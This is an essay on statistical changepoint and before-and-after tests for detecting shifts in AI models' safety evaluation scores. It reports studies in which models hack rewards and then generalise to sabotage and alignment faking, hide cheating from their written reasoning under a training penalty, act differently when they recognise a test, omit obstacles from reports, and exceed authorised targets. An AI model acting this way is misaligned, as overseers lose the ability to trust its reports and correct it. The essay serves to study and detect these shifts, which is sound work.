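# Shared-changepoint models for detecting behaviour shifts across a suite of AI safety evaluations

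## What is a changepoint, and how do safety evaluations become data for finding one?

A changepoint is a point in an ordered series of measurements where the process that produces them changes and stays changed. Niu, Hao and Zhang (2016), in *Multiple Change-point Detection*, trace statistical methods for finding changepoints to the 1950s, and researchers have since applied them to river flow, mining accidents, share prices and genomes. A shared-changepoint model extends these methods to many series at once, to find a point where several of them change together. In AI safety, the series would be an AI model's scores on different tests of its behaviour. The aim would be to detect when retraining or an update has made the AI model less safe, even if the effect is too small to stand out on any one test.

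### From test items to a table

A safety evaluation is a fixed set of test items that yields one score. AIMS's *HarmBench* page, from a research group at Stanford, describes a typical one with 400 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier that labels each reply safe or unsafe. The score is the share of safe replies. It also depends on how the requests are presented and how the replies are judged. The Stanford leaderboard behind the AIMS figures puts each request to the model directly, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different judge model (an AI model that scores another model's answers). These are therefore two separate evaluations, and their scores do not belong in one series.

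Developers run many evaluations together as a suite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and it tracks both how often the model avoids helping with a harmful request and how often it refuses a harmless one. The figures below are from four of its evaluations, for three models in order of release. They are percentages with Anthropic's margins of error, for the models without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds).

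| Evaluation | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless replies | 96.94 (± 0.21) | 96.34 (± 0.16) | 94.67 (± 0.73) |
| Benign requests: refusals | 0.01 (± 0.01) | 0.09 (± 0.02) | 0 |
| Child-safety conversations: appropriate conduct | 88 (± 5) | 86 (± 4) | 84 (± 6) |
| Self-harm conversations: appropriate conduct | 58 (± 14) | 69 (± 9) | 60 (± 14) |

Each row is a series and each column is a run, one pass of the whole suite. A good score is low in the row on benign requests and high in the others, so comparing directions across rows requires flipping a sign first. The margins range from a hundredth of a point to fourteen points. The child-safety row falls from 88 to 86 to 84 in steps well inside the margins, which could be a small real decline or no real change.

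The columns in that table are released models, but they could also be training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless datasets, making five passes over each dataset, and asked the model 1,840 safety questions after every pass. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and rarer towards the end. Strictly speaking, this is not a changepoint, because the rate did not stay at the higher level. Five columns are also too few to search well for one.

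The developer of a hosted model may change it without telling anyone, so calendar dates are the natural columns. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) kept such a record in *GardenBench*, though it covered capability rather than safety. They ran eleven small evaluations of 5 to 12 items each, most of them on images, and tested most of their 16 models every day from 17 to 31 August 2026, at a cost of about $50 a day. In a trial the month before, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to worsen within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported changes to the model.

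A row is usable only while its evaluation stays the same, and evaluations in published reports often change. Anthropic replaced its evaluation of influence operations with a broader one for this release, and attributes differences from its earlier cards to routine updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies, and warns against comparing it directly with scores from older cards. To build a long series, someone therefore has to run the same items, with the same prompts and the same judge, on every model version instead of copying scores from old reports.

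### One series, one break

In the simplest model of a single row, which Niu and colleagues treat as the benchmark case, the scores scatter around one constant level up to some run and around another level afterwards. The changepoint is where the level shifts. Nobody knows in advance where it is or whether there is one.

The usual alternative to changepoint detection is to compare each checkpoint with the next. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a difference between consecutive checkpoints that exceeds a chosen threshold. In its invented example, the threshold is ten percentage points, and a medical assistant recommends urgent care in 90% of emergencies before an update and 20% after it. A drop that large is obvious without statistics. For a small shift, comparing only two checkpoints leaves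 out useful data from every earlier and later run, and the paper itself suggests changepoint methods for finding candidate dates.

The standard way to use all the runs is the CUSUM statistic, short for "cumulative sum". Pick a candidate date. Average the scores before it, average the scores after it, and divide the difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of such a difference when only chance is at work. The result is a z-score. Repeat this for every candidate date and keep the largest value. For n runs, with a possible break after run j:

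C = max over j of |mean after j − mean before j| ÷ ( σ × √(1/j + 1/(n − j)) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score while nothing changes, and the j that gives the largest value is the estimated time of the break. When every item is scored yes or no, σ is √(p(1 − p)/m), the binomial formula for m items and a refusal rate of p. *Exact Tests for Offline Changepoint Detection in Multichannel Binary and Count Data* (2020) scales a CUSUM for yes-or-no data in the same way.

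Suppose a model refuses 90% of the items in a 200-item evaluation, and an update lowers that rate to 86%. The binomial standard error is 2.1 points at 90% and 2.5 points at 86%, so the difference between one run before the update and one run after has a standard error of 3.2 points. The four-point drop then gives a z-score of about 1.2, and an unchanged model would produce a gap that large more than one time in five. With ten runs on each side, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √10 to just over one point, and the z-score rises to about 3.9. These z-scores are averages, and an actual one would vary by about one in either direction.

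A single z-score lands beyond 1.96 by chance 5% of the time, but a record of twenty runs has nineteen candidate dates, so the largest z-score passes 1.96 by chance more often than that. Niu and colleagues call the exact distribution of the maximum "formidable" even for normally distributed data, and statisticians approximate it. A crude but safe correction is to divide the 5% equally among the nineteen dates, which raises the threshold to about 3.0. The z-score from the ten-run comparison still exceeds that threshold on average.

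The same arithmetic suggests that the daily movements in the GardenBench record may not reflect changes in the models. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found movements large enough to reorder the leading models, and took this as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. But with roughly 100 items and a score of 73%, the binomial formula gives each daily score a standard error of about four points. The two leaders were one point apart on average, so they could easily have swapped places without either changing. DeepSeek's two models fluctuated most, but they faced only the 35 text items, for which the standard error is about six points. I would not infer from any of this that a model changed without a CUSUM-type test.

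### What repeating the same items can and cannot do

The binomial formula assumes that the model is equally likely to refuse every item. In practice, a model refuses some requests every time, answers a few every time and varies on the rest, and only this last group adds noise from run to run. Suppose the model always refuses 160 of the 200 items and refuses the other 40 half the time. The average is still 90%, but the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 points instead of 2.1. In general, if the answers are independent, the variance of a run's score is the binomial variance minus a correction, which is the variance of the refusal rates across items divided by the number of items. The binomial figure is therefore an upper bound on run-to-run noise, and the z-scores of 1.2 and 3.9 are conservative.

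How cautious the bound is depends on how often an unchanged model disagrees with itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this for OpenAI's older GPT models, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their figures: the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Refusals may well flip at other rates, but at these rates a run of 200 items would have a standard deviation of 0.8 or 1.3 points, and the four-point fall would have a z-score of 3.4 or 2.1 with a single run on each side. The bound assumes that answers are independent, so anything that pushes many answers the same way in one run can make the noise larger than the bound.

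Repeating the evaluation on the same 200 items does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of items. They represent a much larger population of requests that people might make, and another 200 would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. In its worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly over the whole range, answering each question many times removes at most two thirds of the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and points out that a curve of scores over training shows only prediction noise, since every point uses the same questions.

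Whether this matters depends on the claim. Ten runs on each side can settle whether the model now refuses fewer of these 200 requests. The claim that it has become more compliant in general is about the population of requests, so the evidence for it depends on how the fall is spread across items. If each item became four points less likely to be refused, the choice of items hardly matters. If eight items went from always refused to always answered and the rest did not change, the choice of items contributes a standard error of 1.4 points, and more repeats cannot raise the z-score for the general claim above 2.9.

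Wang's measurements on coding and mathematics tests are mildly reassuring, because prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise when two models answer the same questions, so averaging helps. In one comparison of two training runs on 500 coding problems, averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints raised the z-score from 1.7 to 3.5.

### Looking back and keeping watch

All of this assumes a complete record. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) makes the usual distinction between offline detection, which works on a complete batch, and online detection, which updates with each new data point. An auditor who wants to know when refusals fell last year can use offline detection, because there are runs from before and after the change. A team monitoring a live model needs online detection, and if the change happened yesterday, the team has only one run from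 after it.

The CUSUM idea also works when results arrive one at a time. The simple procedure in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) recomputes the statistic for every candidate date so far after each observation, and raises an alarm once the largest value passes a threshold. With ten runs before the four-point fall, the average z-score at the true date is 1.7 after one run of the updated model, 2.6 after three and 3.2 after five. A threshold of 3.0 would typically trigger an alarm around the fourth or fifth run.

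"CUSUM" refers to more than one statistic. The plain online version adds up all deviations from a known starting level since the record began. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) explains that this averages the signal after the change with all the quiet data before it. Page's version tries every possible starting date for the sum. After 100 quiet runs and five runs at the lower refusal rate, the plain version gives an average z-score of about 0.8, while Page's version gives about 3.9 when the sum starts at the true date of the change.

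Continuous monitoring can raise a false alarm before any change has happened or miss a real change, and both errors are measured in time. The average run length is the expected number of runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of runs between a real change and the alarm. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) calls the goals of a long average run length and a short detection delay "antagonistic". For example, suppose the team flags any single run that lies more than 1.96 standard errors from a well-established 90% baseline. The average run length is then about 20 runs, or one false alarm every three weeks for a daily suite, and the fall to 86% takes about two runs to catch. Raising the threshold to three standard errors increases the average run length to about 370 runs, a year of daily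 testing, but also increases the average delay to about six runs.

No procedure gives the shortest delay for every possible date of change at a given average run length. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts how the mathematician Gary Lorden addressed this by setting a minimum average run length and minimising the worst-case expected delay. How much a delay matters depends on how often the suite runs. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a delay of 60 samples is one second for a fast sensor and two months for a daily test.

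A developer who has just retrained a model may have to decide whether to release it after a single run of the new version. With only that run, a four-point fall on a 200-item evaluation can't be distinguished from chance. But if the retraining shifted scores on several evaluations in the suite, each of those series contains weak evidence of the changepoint. Analysing twenty series together may therefore reveal a change that one series can't.

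## Do safety behaviours shift together when a model changes?

Pooling weak evidence from twenty series helps only if the series shift at the same run. If an update lowers one score and leaves the other nineteen unchanged, those nineteen add only noise. Statisticians call a change sparse when it affects a few series and dense when it affects most. A change can also be mixed in sign, meaning some scores improve while others get worse. Evidence on which pattern to expect comes partly from experiments in which researchers deliberately retrain a model badly, and partly from the results that developers and outside testers publish for new versions.

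### An experiment with known doses of bad training

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford, measures several behaviours after the same retraining, with enough repetition to separate real changes from noise. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The main comparisons are with the version trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

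Each version then went through three batteries of probes. The self-interest battery tests whether the model declines chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. The oversight battery tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both have 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. The third battery has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. A judge model classifies the replies, and the score is the share judged aligned. A falling self-interest score therefore means the model is becoming more self-interested.

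Kaplan first ran a null test to check how much the scores move when nothing has changed. Each of 40 model configurations answered every probe twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one configuration for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

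The noise also determines the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that a comparison would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of the usual 1.96 for statistical significance and 0.84 to reach the 80% detection rate. The values below, in percentage points, are from comparisons in which little or nothing had changed.

| | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
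|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

A ten-point fall in refusals could easily go unnoticed here, while a fall a third that size on self-interest would probably be detected. A battery that seems not to have moved may just be noisier, so it is hard to count how many behaviours a change has affected.

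With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score fell by 12 points when all the training answers were harmful. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 79% to 62%, and its oversight score fell by less than 3 points. Refusals fell the most, but the evidence of a shift is strongest for self-interest. Dividing each fall by a rough standard error taken from Kaplan's figures gives z-scores of about 5.5 for self-interest, 3 for refusals and 1.3 for oversight.

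Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight batteries after a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment. In that run, the overall score of the fully harmful version fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, though the evidence for the oversight drop was only borderline. If the seven dimensions had equal weight and the other five had not changed, the average would have fallen by about 5 points, which is still within that run's margin of error. The 18-point figure is probably too high, because a dimension picked for its large change in a small sample tends to show a smaller change when measured again. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments and found a 12-point fall in self-interest.

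### The same weights with reasoning switched off

Qwen can work through a problem in writing before it answers, and an operator can turn this off. Kaplan ran the same fine-tuned versions with it on and off. The table gives the change in each score, in points, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
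| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Oversight, Qwen, reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At the 75% harmful dose, a suite run with reasoning on would have detected no shift in self-interest, although the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, behaved like Qwen with reasoning off. Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the same dose, the score fell 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of one). Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the fall, though that result is less certain.

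Why this happens is unsettled. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Deliberation may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up under 2% of replies in each of the versions that Kaplan checked, which counts against the explanation that the model reasons its way to a bad intention and then hides it.

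A changepoint model needs to treat the reasoning-on and reasoning-off scores as separate series. A retraining like the 75% one would then appear as a break in most of the reasoning-off series and none of the reasoning-on series. If the suite covered only the default setting, the changepoint model could not detect the change, however it pooled the scores.

Some quantities move after almost any retraining. Qwen almost never ran out of its token allowance before fine-tuning. It ran out at least once on 30% of probes after fine-tuning on correct advice, and on 40% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Correct advice also shifted the power-seeking reading taken from the model's internal activations, and harmful content added a further shift about half that size. Series like these could help to date an update, but a break in them is poor evidence of harm.

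Fine-tuning on correct advice also reduced refusals. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 31 points compared with the original model. Its self-interest score rose 5 points, but that rise is not significant once replies that take no position are excluded. Llama's refusal rate fell 19 points according to the classifier, but a second judge model, which graded replies from 1 to 7, rated Llama's answers to harmful requests slightly higher than before. The Qwen result is more convincing, and it shows that an ordinary, well-meant fine-tune can weaken refusals while a related behaviour stays the same or improves.

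### When narrow training spreads

Kaplan's design builds on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as serving an educational purpose.

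If such spreading were typical, breaks would usually be dense and easy for a shared-changepoint model to detect, but later results are less consistent. Dickson (2025), as Kaplan recounts, fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when the questions asked for answers in a structured data format. The effect also depends on the topic of the fine-tuning data. Insecure code barely affected Qwen 2.5 models in the original study, but Nghiem and colleagues (2026) found that bad medical advice did misalign one of them. Rates this low are also hard to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and the original evaluation had only eight questions.

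The best evidence for a dense break comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on real coding environments where it could cheat, for instance by satisfying the grader without solving the problem. They marked the onset of cheating as the point at which more than 2% of attempts in a training step were successful cheats, and used a run in which they discouraged cheating as the baseline. Misalignment rose at about that point on all six of their evaluations, including tests of sabotage and of pretending to be aligned, so the whole suite, though small, shared a changepoint with a known cause.

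In the same study, further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned again on chat evaluations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent and used tools to carry out tasks. The repair therefore shifted only part of the suite, whereas the first event had shifted all of it. A suite made up mostly of chat questions would have recorded a dense break followed by a full recovery.

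Golechha, Black and Bloom have since studied the question outside a commercial training pipeline in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and released some of their model checkpoints. Anyone who wants to try a shared-changepoint model on a known case could start by running an evaluation suite on those checkpoints.

Cheating can also spread from mild forms to more serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised successful cheating on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. Because all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, this is evidence that closely related evaluations move together, but it is little evidence about whether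 less related ones do, such as evaluations of cheating and of self-harm conversations.

Whether the spread happens suddenly during training is disputed. Turner and colleagues (2025), whose medical data Kaplan used, reported a phase transition, a short stretch of training in which both the model's internals and its behaviour changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible transition in the model's internal representations that predicted the onset of misalignment. It also found the behaviour brittle. Response length largely explained why a handful of good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths but kept the content, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

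The dispute over whether behaviours change abruptly or gradually matters most to a developer who tests many checkpoints within one training run, because a changepoint model assumes an abrupt change and the real one may be gradual. Someone who tests only released versions can ignore it, because all of the training happens between one version and the next, so even a slow change appears as a single jump.

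### What moves in an ordinary release

Nobody deliberately poisons a commercial update, so the experiments may exaggerate how far and how widely behaviour shifts. OpenAI's recent releases give some idea of what normally happens. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looked like a broad improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview gpt 6 astra* describes the new model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also reports results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The scores were 48% for the old model without production safeguards and 0% for the new one. OpenAI built that test after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so it had a strong reason to fix this behaviour, and the change is probably larger than a typical score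 would show.

The next release was more uneven. According to the safety overview discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. They were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports this problem getting worse in two tests, along with fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Jailbreak resistance also worsened during development, and OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response. The larger model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. This makes the other results harder to interpret, because a model that behaves better when it notices a test can keep its scores steady while its conduct elsewhere gets worse. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on ageing tests mean the developer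 is losing ground.

An outside tester found a very narrow change in the same release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening when the separate biological classifiers were switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused in the same condition. Changes on SecureBio's measures of biological capability were mixed, with no distinct step. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. By 6 November it had access to updated configurations, and the updated variant refused every request on the task. All the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

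The refusal failure at SecureBio was sparse and brief. As with reasoning in Kaplan's experiment, an outer layer of the finished product kept a change in the model from affecting the score. A suite that tested only the public product could not have detected the failure, and a suite with twenty broad averages might have missed it too. But the failure was large enough for one well-chosen evaluation to detect on its own, so finding others like it may not require a more elaborate method.

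Anthropic's figures in the previous section suggest the same thing. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the share of harmless replies to harmful requests fell by 2.3 points, about three times the combined margin of error. The changes in the other three rows were within their margins. This looks like a sparse change, but the margins for child safety and self-harm are too wide to tell whether the update changed one behaviour or three.

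Changes are harder to classify when a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, because outsiders often have results from only two dates. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. According to Kaplan's summary, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such a broad reversal suggests a dense change, but two runs can't show whether it came from one update or several.

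### Two measures of one behaviour, moving apart

Scores can also move in opposite directions because they measure the same behaviour differently. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the clearest example, a Google training run in which a penalty meant for cheating accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

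During training, features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it mention them less.

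As a rough calculation, suppose the number of cheats rose by the same 26%. For every 100 cheats at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled while open cheating fell by a tenth. An evaluation based on the reasoning would therefore show an improvement, while one based on the finished code would show a regression.

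Averaging those two evaluations would cancel much of the signal, even though one event changed both. A method that detects only falling scores would do a little better because it would catch the second evaluation, but it would miss the false improvement in the first, which is a valuable clue. Flipping the sign of a row does not solve this, because the reasoning row already has the right sign and is still misleading.

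### Why correlation across models is weak evidence

Published leaderboards have scores for dozens of models, so one could calculate which safety scores correlate across models, but those scores may not shift together when one model changes. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, suggests that a general propensity to bluff could make rates of bad behaviour correlate across tasks, from gaming a coding benchmark to overconfidence about a software tool that does not exist. It also suggests that the correlation might instead come from something like the developer's priorities.

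A correlation between two scores across models doesn't show that the behaviours shift together when a model changes, because differences between developers can produce the same correlation. For example, a careful developer's models might score around 95% on both cyber refusals and child safety, while a careless developer's models score around 80% on both. Across all the models, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly. If the careful developer then retrained a model on a batch of security code, its cyber refusals might fall to 91% while child safety stayed at 95%. The correlation would barely change, because the gap between developers, which reflects years of different choices, is much larger than the effect of one update.

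Two scores can be strongly correlated across versions of a single model without shifting together at every step. In Kaplan's reasoning-off experiment, self-interest and oversight have a correlation of about 0.95 across the six doses, counting the version with correct advice as zero. Yet going from 25% to 50% harmful lowered self-interest by 10 points and oversight by only 1. Going from 90% to 100% lowered self-interest by 7 points, while oversight rose by 2.5, which is within the noise. The two scores share a cause and move in the same direction over the whole range, but a detector might register a change in only one of them at any given step.

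A low correlation across models would not show that behaviours shift separately, either. If every released model scores between 98% and 99% on two evaluations, the scores vary too little to reveal much correlation, but a bad update could still lower both to 90%. It is more useful to measure how each score changes between successive versions of one model line, then correlate those changes across many updates. This requires the evaluations to stay the same throughout. Noise that affects several scores at once also has to be removed first, because it would look like the behaviours shifting together.

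### What a detector has to allow for

Safety behaviours sometimes shift together. When a model learned to cheat on its coding tasks, all six evaluations got worse. But ordinary releases seem to shift only a few scores, and in several cases some scores rose while others fell. A detector tuned only to shifts across most of the suite would detect the most dramatic failures well, but would be weak at detecting a change like the one in the early GPT-6.2 variant, which stopped refusing on one biological benchmark. A detector also cannot rely on the suite's average, which does not change if two evaluations fall by 8 points and two others rise by 8.

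The evaluations whose scores shift tend to be related, and a detector can use this. Training on harmful medical advice moved self-interest scores more than oversight scores, and chat-style safety training repaired chat behaviour but not agentic behaviour. A suite could therefore group its series by behaviour and by setting, with reasoning on and off as separate groups, and look for changepoints within each group as well as across the whole suite. The groups have to be fixed in advance, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the scores can always find a group that moved together.

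Nobody knows how often each pattern occurs. Researchers publish the fine-tuned models that misbehave, and developers highlight the scores that changed, so the examples above are a skewed sample. A developer that has kept its evaluation scores from the last thirty updates could count how many rose and how many fell with each update. Those counts would be a far better basis for choosing a detector than any of the experiments.

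## If the date of the update is known, is a changepoint model needed?

A developer that retrains a model knows when it did so, and can compare the suite's results on the old and new versions without searching a record for the date of a break. In the earlier example of twenty runs, searching over nineteen candidate dates raised the threshold from a z-score of 1.96 to about 3.0. To catch a real change 80% of the time, the average z-score must be 2.8 with a known date and about 3.8 without one. Since z-scores grow with the square root of the amount of data, searching takes nearly twice as many runs.

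For one retraining on a known date, a direct comparison is therefore better than a changepoint model. It also allows a more sensitive test than the one used so far, because both versions of the model answer the same items.

### Counting the items that flip

The z-score of 1.2 for a four-point fall on 200 items was calculated as if the two scores were independent. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that percentages from the same subjects are not independent, and that only the subjects whose result changed matter for the comparison. In a safety evaluation, those are the items that flip between refused and answered. If the model has not changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way.

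Suppose the old version refuses 180 of the 200 items and the new one refuses 172. If 11 items flipped to answered and 3 flipped to refused, the question is how often 14 coin tosses give at least 11 heads. The answer is 2.9% of the time. The independent comparison puts the chance of such a fall at about 11%. But the same four-point fall can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many items flipped:

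| Refused → answered | Answered → refused | Chance of a fall this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 11 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 14 | 6 | 5.8% |
| 18 | 10 | 9.2% |

With b harmful flips and c harmless ones, an approximate z-score is (b − c) ÷ √(b + c), and McNemar's original statistic is its square. With 11 harmful flips and 3 harmless ones, the z-score is 2.1, so a single run of each version can sometimes provide usable evidence. Like the binomial formula, the coin-toss calculation assumes that answers are independent, and it overstates the evidence when they are not.

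### Combining benchmarks on a known date

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test as the basis of a method for whole suites. The paper applies it to compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. It compares compressed versions of Llama and Mistral models with the originals on six capability benchmarks totalling 25,282 items. It does not cover retraining or safety, but the calculation would be the same for a retrained model.

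They began by rerunning an unchanged Llama model with 8 billion parameters, once under identical conditions and three times with different software or hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items flipped, even with random sampling switched off, because small rounding errors can change an answer. The flips went both ways in similar numbers, and the tests flagged none of the four reruns.

The direction of the flips was more informative than their number. One compressed version flipped 8.7% of the items, but 1,095 got worse and 1,106 got better, which is no evidence of degradation. Another flipped 9.0%, with 1,241 worse and 1,042 better. A model with unchanged accuracy would produce an imbalance that large about once in 60,000 comparisons.

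Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to combine the benchmarks into one decision. The pooled test adds up the flips as if all the items came from one benchmark. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest z-score for a decline and simulates how large that maximum would be by chance. Fisher's method calculates a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing changed) for each benchmark, then combines them by adding their logarithms. In simulations with up to twenty benchmarks, the pooled test was best at detecting a small decline in all of them, the max-drop test was best when only one declined, and Fisher's method came between the two. The pooled test alone is therefore a poor choice for a developer who expects only a few benchmarks to change.

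For example, when one of the Llama models was compressed, 577 items across the whole suite got worse and 549 got better, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, 17 got worse and only 4 got better, and the max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. That could be a real sparse decline or luck. The study made 17 comparisons, and even if nothing had changed in any of them, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one max-drop result this extreme.

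Kübler and colleagues claim that their tests can confidently attribute a fall of 0.3% to real degradation. The evidence is one compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which did worse than the original on 453 of 20,282 items and better on 395. The p-values were 0.025 for the pooled test, 0.046 for max-drop and 0.076 for Fisher's method. They flag a model when any of the three is below 0.05, a rule that can produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. They also tested 13 compressed models, so one result at this level is modest evidence. Confidence is better justified for another version of the same model, whose score fell by 0.6 points with a pooled p-value of about 1 in 75,000.

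Their advice to save money by removing items that rarely flip needs care in a safety suite. Such items add cost without helping the test. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 items and found 5,604 that never changed. Dropping those would have lost only 11% to 14% of the flips in two compressed models. But in a safety evaluation, the items that never flip include the requests that the model always refuses. The early GPT-6.2 variant that SecureBio tested failed on requests of this kind, which trimming might have removed from the suite.

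These tests pool evidence across a suite without searching for a date. When the date is certain, they are enough to decide whether results on the suite got worse.

### Large movements under a small average

Even when the date of an update is known, a test of the average can miss much of what changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether an individual patient has improved, to language models by treating each test item as a patient. The index is the z-score of one patient's change, and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. Cacioli asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and compared Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

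Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 items reliably improving and 254 reliably getting worse. The rest showed no reliable change, mostly because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. The typical reliable change was about nine answers in ten. Llama's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, again with many items improving and many getting worse, but the paper's percentages for that pair imply conflicting counts of changed items, 426 in one place and 591 in another.

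Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to estimate how many declines chance would produce, and Qwen's 254 declines fell short of the resulting threshold of 299. Giving each of the 560 changed items a random direction would produce almost exactly the same threshold, so the check seems to show only that declines did not outnumber improvements. It does not mean the declines were noise, since a shift of nine answers in ten samples of an item is very unlikely to happen by chance.

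The losses were also concentrated by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while it improved in law, economics and psychology, and Qwen 3 got worse at law while it improved in the other three. If refusals behave similarly, a model could refuse more requests about fraud and fewer about pathogens while its average refusal rate stayed the same. Running the before-and-after test on each group of items, with the groups fixed in advance, would address this. Repeating each item also helps, because for the Llama pair, a single answer per item missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

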